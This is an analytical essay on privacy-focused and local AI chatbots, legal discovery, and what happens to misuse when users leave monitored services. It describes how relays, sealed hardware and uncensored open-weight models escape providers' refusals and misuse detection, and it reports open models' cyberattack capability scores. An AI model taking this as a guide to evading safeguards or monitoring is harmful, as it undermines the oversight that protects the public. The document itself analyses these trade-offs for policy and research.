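If these arrangements work as described, a court order to OpenAI would yield little, and any chat OpenAI still had wouldn't carry the user's name or IP address. The user's own copy is easier to get. Duck.ai saves recent chats on the device by default. According to DuckDuckGo, Safari deletes them if the user doesn't visit the site for more than seven days, while some other browsers keep them indefinitely. For someone who already expects a lawsuit, Safari's automatic deletion could conflict with the duty to preserve evidence.

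A relay also can't hide what the prompt reveals. People asking for advice about a partner or a colleague tend to name them. McMurray and Tirmazi (2025), in *Whistledown*, report that early users of their company's chatbot were swapping in fake names by hand. Their software automatically replaces names throughout a conversation, changing "Mary" to "Lily" for example, and restores them in the reply. But Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, warn that removing names gives a false sense of safety, because an attacker can often work out the missing details from the rest of the text. For example, a spouse who read a chat about "Lily," two children and a secret savings account could probably tell who it was about.

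Relays do best on quality. Duck.ai offers GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 for free. DuckDuckGo charges $9.99 a month for a plan that adds stronger models and a VPN, and $19.99 for one with Claude Opus 5.5. Duck.ai doesn't offer Anthropic's Fable models, some of which fall under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

Models used through Duck.ai still come with the refusals that the model companies built into them. DuckDuckGo's terms repeat the companies' bans on weapons, malware and sexual content, and the service may block a prompt. Checks on a single exchange can still work, but a model company sees everyone on Duck.ai as one customer. It can't easily tell one person sending 300 variations of a forbidden request from 300 people sending one each, and it can't ban that person. DuckDuckGo can suspend access, but it doesn't store prompts, so it can't search them for a pattern.

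### Encrypted history at Proton Lumo

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched the chatbot Lumo in July 2025. Lumo runs open-weight models on Proton's servers. Proton encrypts messages in transit differently from saved history, and the two methods give very different protection.

When someone sends a message, Proton's app encrypts it with a new key, then encrypts that key so that only the model server can decrypt it. Proton's other systems pass the message along without being able to read it. The model server decrypts the message, generates a reply and encrypts the reply with the same key. The server stores nothing afterward, so the app has to resend the whole conversation with each new message.

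The model on Proton's server works on readable text. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer answer a question without decrypting it, but Proton points to experiments in which a single reply took more than a day. Until the technique gets faster, users have to trust Proton's promise that the server keeps no logs. Proton holds the key to the server and could in principle change the software to record messages.

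Saved history is safer because the app encrypts each finished conversation with keys that depend on the user's password, and Proton stores a version it can't open. If Proton were ordered to turn over old chats, it would produce unreadable files. The copy in the user's browser has the same encryption, so a police examiner or spouse with the laptop would also need the password. LM Studio's logs, by contrast, are readable. Encryption doesn't protect against discovery, because the user knows the password and has to hand over relevant chats.

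Lumo has a limited free version. The paid plan cost $12.99 a month at launch (Smith, 2025, *Proton Announced 'Lumo' as a Privacy-First Chatbot*). TechRadar's *Lumo AI review*, which seems to describe an early version, found it weaker than the leading chatbots. Proton has since released Lumo 2.0, whose best model scored 240% higher than Lumo 1.4 on a combined index of nine benchmarks, according to 9to5Mac's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0 with image generation, memory, private web search, more*. A gain that large may mostly reflect how poor the old version was. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says that for many uses people can no longer tell Lumo from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. That is believable for everyday questions but less so for hard ones.

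Proton's account of Lumo's security doesn't mention any check for misuse. The models presumably keep the refusals their developers trained into them. Proton can't search saved conversations for patterns, since it can't read them.

### Venice as a business and a source of uncensored models

Venice, founded by Erik Voorhees, markets itself as a private and uncensored alternative to ChatGPT. It offers over 200 models, including open-weight ones on its own systems and closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and lets users choose how much moderation they want, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation*. The company had 3 million users by April 2026 and reportedly earns over $70 million a year at its current rate. It was already profitable when it raised the $65 million, its first outside money, according to The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series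 A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly*.

Most users probably pay nothing. Datawallet's *Venice AI Explained* lists a free tier and plans from $18 to $200 a month. If all of Venice's revenue came from people on the cheapest plan, there would be about 325,000 of them, or 11% of users. The real share is probably lower, because some customers pay much more and developers pay to build on Venice's models. Still, Venice's profit is evidence that some people will pay for privacy, looser rules or both, though it's impossible to tell which from the revenue because Venice sells them together.

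According to Venice's *Privacy*, each model comes with one of four levels of protection:

| Level | What happens to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice hides the user's identity, but the model company can read the prompt |
| Private | A contract forbids the host to keep the text |
| Trusted execution | The model runs in sealed hardware, but the prompt passes through Venice first |
| End-to-end encrypted | The user's device encrypts the prompt, and only sealed hardware decrypts it |

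At Venice's private level, the machine that runs the model still processes the current conversation as readable text, according to NEAR AI, which supplies sealed hardware to Venice. Venice keeps saved chats in the user's browser, where they are open to the same searches and demands as saved Duck.ai chats.

Venice can hold account details, IP addresses, the time of each request and the model the user picked. Investigators with a warrant could therefore learn that someone used an uncensored model late on a particular night, but not what they asked. In some criminal cases, the time alone would be useful to prosecutors.

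Refusals depend on the model. Claude refuses the same things through Venice as elsewhere, while an uncensored model refuses very little. Venice may use its account and usage data to prevent abuse, but it has no stored prompts to check. A person who picks an uncensored model at the private level is therefore close to unmonitored, even though a company hosts the model. They also need no special hardware or technical skill.

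### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is meant to replace the promise not to look with something a user can check. Part of a processor, the enclave, runs in isolation, so that even the operator of the machine can't see into its memory. By Bednar's account, a session works like this:

1. The enclave creates a pair of keys, a public one that encrypts and a private one that decrypts. The private key never leaves the enclave and disappears when the machine restarts.
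2. The processor signs a statement, the attestation, that contains the public key and a digital fingerprint of the software inside.
3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published code.
4. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the enclave can read it.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) describe a version in which the enclave proves it is running on a genuine Nvidia H100 chip in the right mode. They chose this approach because other techniques either made the answers worse or were at least thousands of times slower.

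Duck.ai runs gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B this way for free, through a company called Tinfoil. The user gives up the stronger closed models, but doesn't need 60 GB of memory at home. Venice's end-to-end encrypted level is less convenient. It switches off web search and memory, and Bednar found that a coding assistant using it stopped working after a few exchanges.

Bednar wrote a program that connects to this level of Venice and spent a few days auditing it in the summer of 2026. The attestation proved less than the phrase "private inference" suggests:

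- A gateway decrypts the prompt before it reaches the machine that runs the model, and passes it on over encrypted connections.
- The gateway assembles its code each time it starts, so the fingerprint doesn't cover everything that runs.
- Someone may have installed an administrator's login key, and the attestation wouldn't reveal it.
- Error logs could contain fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway records whether the next machine passed its check, but on Venice's route it doesn't stop if the check fails.

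Bednar still considers this much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise, and that seems fair. Andrew Miller, who tests about twenty such services every day, independently found that Venice's attestation covers only parts of the system.

Users also have to trust the chipmaker. Bednar argues that Intel would never help a small company such as Venice fake an attestation, because getting caught would ruin Intel's reputation. That is a good argument about a business partner but a weaker one about a government, which could order a chipmaker to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone.

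Sealed hardware is strong protection against an ordinary subpoena, since an operator can't hand over text it has never been able to read. For the same reason, nobody can review a suspicious conversation. A model trained to refuse certain requests can still do so. DuckDuckGo also sends uploaded images and files, but not text, to a moderation company, separately from the encrypted channel, to check for child sexual abuse material.

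### DeepSeek's app and other offshore hosts

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes open-weight models and also runs its own app. The app is an ordinary hosted chatbot. For an American user, it differs from a US chatbot mainly in which government can compel the company to hand over conversations. A lawyer in Ohio would struggle to enforce a subpoena in China, while the Chinese authorities could obtain the same records much more easily.

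DeepSeek came under scrutiny when its R1 model became popular in January 2025 because the company appeared to send user data to China, according to Cointelegraph. Voorhees responded that when people used R1 through Venice, "none of it is going anywhere." Venice could offer this because R1 is an open-weight model. People who like DeepSeek's models therefore don't have to let DeepSeek store their data. For most of them, DeepSeek's own app is probably the worst choice for privacy, though it may suit someone who fears only American courts.

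For Americans, Lumo is also an offshore service. Proton says its European servers put user data beyond American data requests. That is probably true of orders sent directly to Proton, but governments can ask each other for help. US police can use the same route to seek data from OpenAI's Irish company.

An offshore host can refuse requests and monitor users just as OpenAI can, but it has less reason to report someone to the police in another country. A threat that OpenAI would have reported to the FBI might only get the user's account banned.

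### The services side by side

The entries for DeepSeek follow from how a hosted service abroad works in general, not from a test of the app.

| Service | Demand to the provider | Demand to the user | Seizure of the device | Reading by staff | Refusal of harmful requests | Detection of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for comparison | Can produce the text | Reaches saved chats | Exposes chats if signed in | Possible | Yes | Yes, across conversations |
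| Local model in LM Studio | Nothing to produce | Reaches saved chats | Exposes readable logs | No | Trained refusals, which users can remove | None |
| Duck.ai with an OpenAI or Anthropic model | Usually little or nothing | Reaches saved chats | Exposes saved chats | Unlikely | Yes | Single exchanges and uploaded files |
| Duck.ai with sealed hardware | No readable text | Reaches saved chats | Exposes saved chats | Hardware prevents it | Trained refusals | Uploaded files only |
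| Proton Lumo | Encrypted history | Reaches saved chats | Password protects chats | Proton promises not to log | Probably trained refusals | None described |
| Venice, private | Account and usage data | Reaches saved chats | Exposes saved chats | Contract forbids keeping text | Depends on the model | Usage data only |
| Venice, end-to-end encrypted | Account and usage data | Reaches saved chats | Exposes saved chats | Hardware mostly prevents it | Depends on the model | Usage data only |
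| DeepSeek's own app | Hard from the US, easier from China | Reaches saved chats | Exposes chats if signed in | Possible | Yes, under DeepSeek's rules | Possible |

The column for a demand to the user has the same entry in every row. Encryption keeps out people who don't have the key, but in a lawsuit the court orders the user, who has it, to produce the chats.

Bednar ranks a user's own hardware first among private options, above sealed hardware and no-log promises. That order is right for someone worried about the operator, but Lumo may be safer than a local model with readable logs if the concern is a police search.

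### Choosing a service for a divorce

Suppose someone is thinking about divorce and wants to ask how courts divide a house and whether an affair matters. They use ChatGPT now and are considering Duck.ai or a local model on their laptop. Under the choice rule, they should move if the gains in privacy and freedom, *P* + *F*, exceed the loss in quality and the cost of switching, *Q* + *C*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chats would cost this person $20,000 in the settlement if they came out. The chance that the spouse's lawyer gets them through discovery is 1 in 100, an expected loss of $200. The chance that they come out through OpenAI is 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of $2. Moving to Duck.ai or a model on a laptop removes only the $2, because chats saved there are just as open to discovery. Someone who doesn't know this may think that moving removes the full $202.

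*F* is zero, because ChatGPT already answers general questions about divorce. Duck.ai's terms might even be stricter, since they prohibit "providing legal, financial, or medical advice," although that wording may be aimed at people who advise others.

| | Duck.ai | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in quality, *Q* | $0 | $50 |
| Cost of switching, *C* | $1 | $50 |
| Net gain if the person knows about discovery | $1 | −$98 |
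| Net gain if they think moving solves everything | $201 | $102 |

For a user with accurate beliefs, Duck.ai is barely worth the trouble and the local model isn't worth it. Both look attractive to a user with mistaken beliefs, but Duck.ai is still worth $99 more than the local model. Spending $10,000 on hardware to improve the local model's answers makes no sense in either case.

They could try to reduce the $200 by turning off saved chats. Duck.ai allows this, but ChatGPT also has temporary chats, so it isn't much of a reason to switch. Turning off saved chats is also risky once a divorce case is likely, since a judge may struggle to tell a privacy setting from an attempt to avoid leaving evidence.

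The spouse may be a bigger threat than the spouse's lawyer. If the couple share a laptop, switching from a password-protected ChatGPT account to a local model with readable logs could make the conversations easier for the spouse to read. Lumo would offer better protection in this case.

The local model is a better choice than Duck.ai only if the person thinks it would prevent more than $99 in expected losses that Duck.ai would not. With $20,000 at stake, that means a chance of more than about 1 in 200 that DuckDuckGo or a model company keeps the chat and it gets out. DuckDuckGo's terms give little reason to expect a risk that high, but someone who assumes every company lies about its logs could easily believe it.

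## How many users have moved, and why

The options that protect users best are also the ones whose use is hardest to measure. Surveys and company figures cover hosted chatbots fairly well and private services roughly, but no company knows how many people are talking to a local model. The best evidence for local models is indirect, such as the software people publish to run them.

### Hosted chatbots kept growing

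In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The new wording leaves out people who tried one and stopped, so actual growth may have been greater than 16 points.

Pew has asked about ChatGPT for longer:

| Survey | US adults who use ChatGPT |
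|---|---|
| July 2023 | 18% |
| February–March 2024 | 23% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% |
| February 2026 | 44% |

The court order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats came on May 13, 2025, between the last two surveys. ChatGPT's share rose by 10 points that year and by 11 the year before. The one-point difference could easily be sampling error, and the wording of the question also changed. If the order drove people away, too few left to stop ChatGPT's growth.

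Pew's figures can't show whether people also use other chatbots. Pew asked about seven brands, all hosted: ChatGPT, Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%). It asked each respondent about ChatGPT and only three of the others. Someone who uses only a local model might say yes to the general question and no to every brand, but so might a Gemini user who wasn't asked about Gemini.

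People also kept bringing sensitive subjects to chatbots. In the February 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users said they get medical advice from chatbots, and 20% said they get emotional support or advice. Pew has no matching figures from before the order, so these shares could have been higher a year earlier.

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in February 2026. By the end of July it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early December ChatGPT passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report.

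Growth this fast can hide many departures. If 1% of February's users had left for local models, that would be 9 million people, a huge number for local AI. ChatGPT would still have had a net gain of about 300 million users, and nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed the loss.

### Private services and local software

Venice had 3 million users in April 2026, about one for every 300 weekly ChatGPT users at the time. That ratio may overstate Venice's share, because its total may include people who signed up once and never came back, while OpenAI's figure covers a single week. Duck.ai's user base is harder to measure because the service relays messages anonymously, which makes it easier to count messages than people.

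The largest published number for local models comes from the company behind Ollama, which says in *all aboard open models* (2026) that it serves 8.9 million developers. Even if all of them ran a model at home, they would equal less than 1% of ChatGPT's users that month.

This figure is too high because it includes developers who use Ollama's cloud models or build products for an employer, and too low because it leaves out people who use LM Studio or another program. Ollama published it while announcing an $88 million investment, which gave the company a reason to choose its most generous count.

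Ollama says its customers care most about ownership, affordability and privacy. By privacy it means that data never has to leave the user's machine. That would appeal to people worried about a subpoena, but also to people worried about hackers or about protecting an employer's trade secrets. The number of people who install Ollama doesn't show which of these concerns led them to it.

### A census of uncensored models

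The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. It used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them made to run on ordinary computers.

The copies are the same models in different formats, so adding the two numbers would overstate how many different models are available. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. The totals also depend on how researchers search and what they include. 10a Labs cites two earlier studies that found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models.

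On GitHub, where programmers publish code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous because they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

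The 25% is a share of applications, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the people who run uncensored models are criminals. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, so even the share of applications could be quite inaccurate.

Most of these applications probably have very few users. GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it, and the 1,643 applications had just over 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. A few may reach a much larger audience. The code for 110 of them mentions the messaging service Telegram, where a developer can offer an uncensored model as a bot to people who have never installed a model themselves. The census leaves out private code and the main Chinese platforms.

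A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that fear of courts gives nobody a reason to choose an uncensored model, since an ordinary local model that refuses some requests keeps conversations from a provider just as well. In the choice rule, uncensored models add to *F*, the gain in freedom, but not to *P*, the gain in privacy. The parent in the custody case who downloads Google's Gemma to ask about an old drinking problem would not appear in this census. The census is better evidence on content rules than on legal exposure, and it can't show how many people left a hosted chatbot for either reason.

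### Easier installation

The number of new applications began to climb faster in mid-2025. 10a Labs attributes this to Ollama's library of ready-to-run models, which had matured by then and let developers add a model to an application with a single command. The preservation order came at about the same time, so a supporter of the hypothesis could cite the faster growth as evidence, but 10a Labs' explanation is more ordinary.

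The applications fit this account. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face, which takes more work. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its inclusion in Ollama's library.

The number of applications had already been growing quickly for months when the supply of models increased, so a larger supply can't have started that growth. Until November 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then a new tool made them much easier to produce, and the rate rose to about 338.

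Still, easy installation explains how people got a model better than why they wanted one. It lowers *C*, the cost of switching, so a small gain in privacy or freedom is enough to make someone move. Some developers could have wanted a model because of the court order and used Ollama to get one. 10a Labs had no comparison group, so its explanation also rests on two things happening at about the same time.

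I think installation explains the move better than the order does, because it also explains which models developers chose. Fear of discovery doesn't explain why they picked Dolphin, or why one in six applications is a cybersecurity tool.

### Price and the companies that switched

Another reason companies use open-weight models is that they are cheap. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees attributed this use to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models, and found that much of it is hard to track.

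Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from the three companies in the investigation:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only because an independent developer recognized it.

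Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not appear in sales figures. Cursor's customers were using an open-weight model without having chosen to, and many presumably still thought it was Anysphere's own.

A guest who writes to Airbnb's assistant is using a hosted chatbot, so a lawyer can subpoena Airbnb just as they can subpoena OpenAI. Airbnb can also watch for misuse. Figures for the growth of open-weight models combine companies that host them for customers, as Airbnb does, with people who run a model on a private laptop, and the companies may well account for most of the growth.

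The committees had political reasons to concentrate on price. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and the chairmen want the country to build a competitor. A company that ran its own model partly to keep customers' data away from OpenAI would not fit that account well. But the committees examined internal documents, and most accounts of why people switch lack that kind of evidence.

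In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says companies will always overlook security for a lower upfront cost. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face and appeal to cost-conscious developers, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

The sacrifice in quality has also become small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a combined index of benchmarks, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it took the scores from an independent tester. This lowers *Q* in the choice rule, at least for people who can afford to run the best open models, which most people with a laptop cannot.

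Price is a much weaker motive for individuals. ChatGPT has a free version, and running a model at home saves money mainly for heavy users who already own a powerful computer.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Totals like these can't separate one cause from another, but a sudden change in a single country can help. Italy had such a change on April 1, 2023, when its data protection authority, which had banned Replika two months earlier, blocked ChatGPT. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April.

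In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied how Italians reacted in the first week of the national block, using Google searches about VPNs and the number of people using Tor. Both tools offer a way around such a block.

A simple comparison of Italy before and after the ban would have included everything else that happened that week, such as the approach of Easter. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore used a version of the synthetic control method, as Lang and colleagues did for age-check laws:

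1. They collected daily figures for Italy and other EU countries on working days from March 13 to April 7.
2. From the days before the ban, a statistical model learned how Italy's figures moved in relation to the other countries'.
3. The model used the other countries' figures after the ban to predict Italy's.
4. The difference between Italy's real figures and the prediction is the estimated effect.

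On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52.2 points above the prediction. They fell over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points above the prediction for the week. These are points on Google's scale of relative popularity, not percentages of all Italian searches. People may have stopped searching once they found a VPN that worked, which would explain the quick decline.

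The Tor results are less convincing. The number of people who connected in the standard way barely changed, while the number who used bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor network, rose by about 9.4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges because they are harder to detect and so less likely to get users blocked from ChatGPT. I doubt this, because a bridge hides the use of Tor only from the user's internet provider. A website sees the address where the traffic leaves the network, which is the same kind of public address with or without a bridge. Some Italians may have used bridges because they thought it would help.

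*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) revised an earlier version and changed its main conclusion about programmers. The first version studied about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and measured output by how often they released finished software. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days. The revision added Spain, covered more than 36,000 users and measured output more broadly. It found that less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce something, while the likelihood hardly changed for experienced ones.

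The VPN and Tor estimates are unchanged but now appear in an appendix. Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence tentative in the new version and point out that they had no daily data on actual VPN use. Searches are an imperfect measure of use because someone can search for a VPN without installing it.

Even so, the direction of the effect fits the hypothesis poorly. A regulator had just announced that ChatGPT mishandled people's data, and the visible reaction was a rush to regain access to it. A VPN hid users' location, but anyone who got back in was using the same monitored service. OpenAI still received their prompts, its model still refused the same requests, and its staff could still ban them.

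The ban put much more pressure on users to switch than any court order, because it took the service away completely. But it also affected people who had no worries about privacy, and they had no reason to look for anything other than ChatGPT. There were far fewer alternatives in April 2023, when local models were much weaker than they are now and neither Lumo nor Ollama existed. An Italian who lost ChatGPT today might well try a local model first.

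### A test of legal exposure

A similar comparison could test whether legal exposure makes people move. There are two obvious dates to use: May 13, 2025, the date of the preservation order, and February 17, 2026, the date of Judge Rakoff's written opinion in *Heppner*. Researchers would measure the use of local and private services before and after each one, then subtract the change in a group that the ruling didn't affect:

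effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

*A* is the share of the affected group that uses such a service, *B* is the share of the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share rises from 2.0% to 2.6% among ordinary ChatGPT users and from 3.0% to 3.4% in the comparison group. The effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. Without the comparison group, a researcher would have attributed the full 0.6 points to the court, three times as much.

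Researchers studying the 2025 order could compare ordinary ChatGPT users with Enterprise and Edu customers, whom the order exempted. Because these groups differ, researchers would first have to check that they had been following similar trends before the order. The effect of *Heppner* is harder to isolate because its reasoning could apply to any chatbot with terms like Claude's. The best comparison there is with people outside the United States, since American privilege rules rarely matter to them.

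In both cases, the comparison group might get scared too. An employee with an Enterprise account might read that a court is saving everyone's deleted chats and not realize that theirs are exempt. If they also install a local model, the test will underestimate the effect.

Many users may have heard about the May order only in June, when OpenAI objected to it, so researchers should look for a change when press coverage peaked rather than when the order was issued. They could also look for a reversal after September 26, 2025, when the obligation to preserve new chats ended. If fear of the order sent people to other services, some of them should have returned after that date.

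The type of conversation that moves would help to identify the cause:

| Cause | When use should change | What should move |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | After news of a ruling | Questions about lawsuits, crime or custody |
| Content rules | After a new filter or age check | Roleplay and requests that the old service refuses |
| Easier installation | After a software release | All kinds of conversation |
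| Price | After a price change | Heavy use, mostly by companies |

Questions about recipes make a good control because no one needs to hide them from a judge. If users stop asking ChatGPT for recipes as fast as they stop asking it about custody, something other than the court is responsible. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a similar check by looking at GitHub activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as making a project public.

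None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison for either ruling. Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey came close by accident. Its interviews ran from February 17, the day of Rakoff's opinion, to February 23, so none took place before the opinion. Pew also didn't ask about local models.

The main obstacle is data, because neither OpenAI nor Ollama can follow a user from one to the other. Researchers would need volunteers who let software record which chatbots and programs they open and the general topic of each conversation. By the standard formula, a study needs about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%. Measuring the same people before and after would reduce that number, but Pew's entire sample was 5,119.

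With a randomized experiment, researchers would not have to search for a comparison group. They could show one group of volunteers a message about subpoenas, a second a message about AI training and advertising, and a third something unrelated. Any difference between the first two groups would be due to worry about legal exposure rather than about privacy in general. Researchers would still have to record what people do over several weeks, because many will say they plan to install a local model and never do.

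Both designs would probably underrepresent worried users, because people who are really afraid that a court will read their chats are unlikely to let a university record which chatbots they use.

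## What happens to misuse when users leave monitored services

Most people who move to unmonitored models probably mean no harm. Those who do escape the provider's safeguards but may also end up with a weaker model, so moving can increase or reduce the harm they do.

### An illustrative calculation

Let *d* be the share of harmful users a provider stops, whether by refusing, banning or reporting them. Let *c* be the harmful help an unmonitored model gives, as a fraction of what a hosted model gives someone it fails to stop. If each harmful user who gets through on a hosted service does one unit of harm, a user who stays does 1 − *d* units on average, and a user who moves does *c*. Moving raises total harm when

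*c* > 1 − *d*.

Take 1,000 harmful users, with *d* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5. These numbers are invented.

| | Harm by those who stay | Harm by those who move | Total harm | Cases the provider catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 400 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| 100 move | 360 | 50 | 410 | 540 |
| 100 move and 50 more give up | 340 | 50 | 390 | 510 |

In the last row, recorded misuse falls by 15% but harm falls by only 2.5%. If nobody gives up, recorded misuse falls by 10% while harm rises by 2.5%. A provider that judged its safeguards by the number of cases it caught could report progress in a year when harm rose.

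The people who give up matter because anything that drives users off a service, such as a new filter, will discourage some of them altogether. If *m* people move and *g* give up, harm changes by

*m* × (*c* − (1 − *d*)) − *g* × (1 − *d*).

With these values, harm rises only if movers outnumber quitters by more than four to one.

The result is sensitive to *c*. Here 100 people move, 50 give up and *d* stays at 0.6:

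| *c* | Total harm | Change from 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 360 | −10% |
| 0.5 | 390 | −2.5% |
| 0.6 | 400 | None |
| 0.8 | 420 | +5% |
| 1.0 | 440 | +10% |

The provider catches 510 people in every row, so its own figures can't distinguish a good outcome from a bad one.

The better a provider's safeguards, the more harm each departure adds. If a provider stops 90% of harmful users, those who stay do an average of 0.1 units of harm each, and a user who moves to even a poor alternative (*c* = 0.2) does twice as much. This doesn't justify weak safeguards, because with *d* = 0.9, total harm is 100 if everyone stays and 140 if 100 people move to a model with *c* = 0.5, both far below 400.

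### If the most skilled users move first

The calculation so far treats all harmful users alike, but running an open-weight model takes some skill, and skilled users can do more damage. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful users each do three units of harm when nobody stops them. Total harm starts at 480 units. If those 100 move to open-weight models and 50 of the others give up, total harm rises to 490, while the number of users the provider catches still falls from 600 to 510.

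Skilled users probably also get more out of a weak model, because they can break a task into steps and fix its mistakes. If *c* is 0.7 for them and nothing else changes, harm rises by 15% to 550.

However, skilled users may also be better at avoiding detection. If the provider stops only 30% of them, the 100 skilled users do 210 units of harm if they stay and, with *c* back at 0.5, 150 if they move. Many would presumably stay, because moving would mean giving up a better model to escape safeguards that rarely affected them.

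Besides providers, banks stop misuse by blocking payments, and security teams do so by cutting off intruders. If banks and security teams prevent half of the remaining harm whichever model the offender used, every total is halved, but moving still raises harm only when *c* exceeds 1 − *d*.

### How much help an open-weight model gives

The best measurements of *c* come from hacking tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that was about to become open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers turned off system-level safeguards on the American models, so the results compare what each model can do with few restrictions on the user, which is close to the definition of *c*.

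One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, ExploitBench, asked for working attack code against known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the overall scores to one decimal place. Dividing Kimi K3's results by those of the top American models gives a rough *c* for each task:

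| Task | Kimi K3 | Top US models | Rough *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Overall exploit score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 0.42 |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 |

With *d* = 0.6, moving raises harm if *c* is above 0.4, so the answer depends on which row best matches what offenders want to do. Few offenders need a new Chrome exploit. For writing scam messages or editing propaganda, which much older models did well, *c* is probably close to 1.

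Repeated attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. With a one-in-ten chance per attempt, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a well-defended network, the alerts from ten attempts might get the attacker locked out.

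Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so an attacker with a fixed budget could take on about 45 times as many such tasks with DeepSeek.

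Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the test:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on December 3, 2026 |

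The gap in hacking narrowed on AISI's tests, from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, used a different index, so the slightly longer lag on that index doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Raschka compared only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

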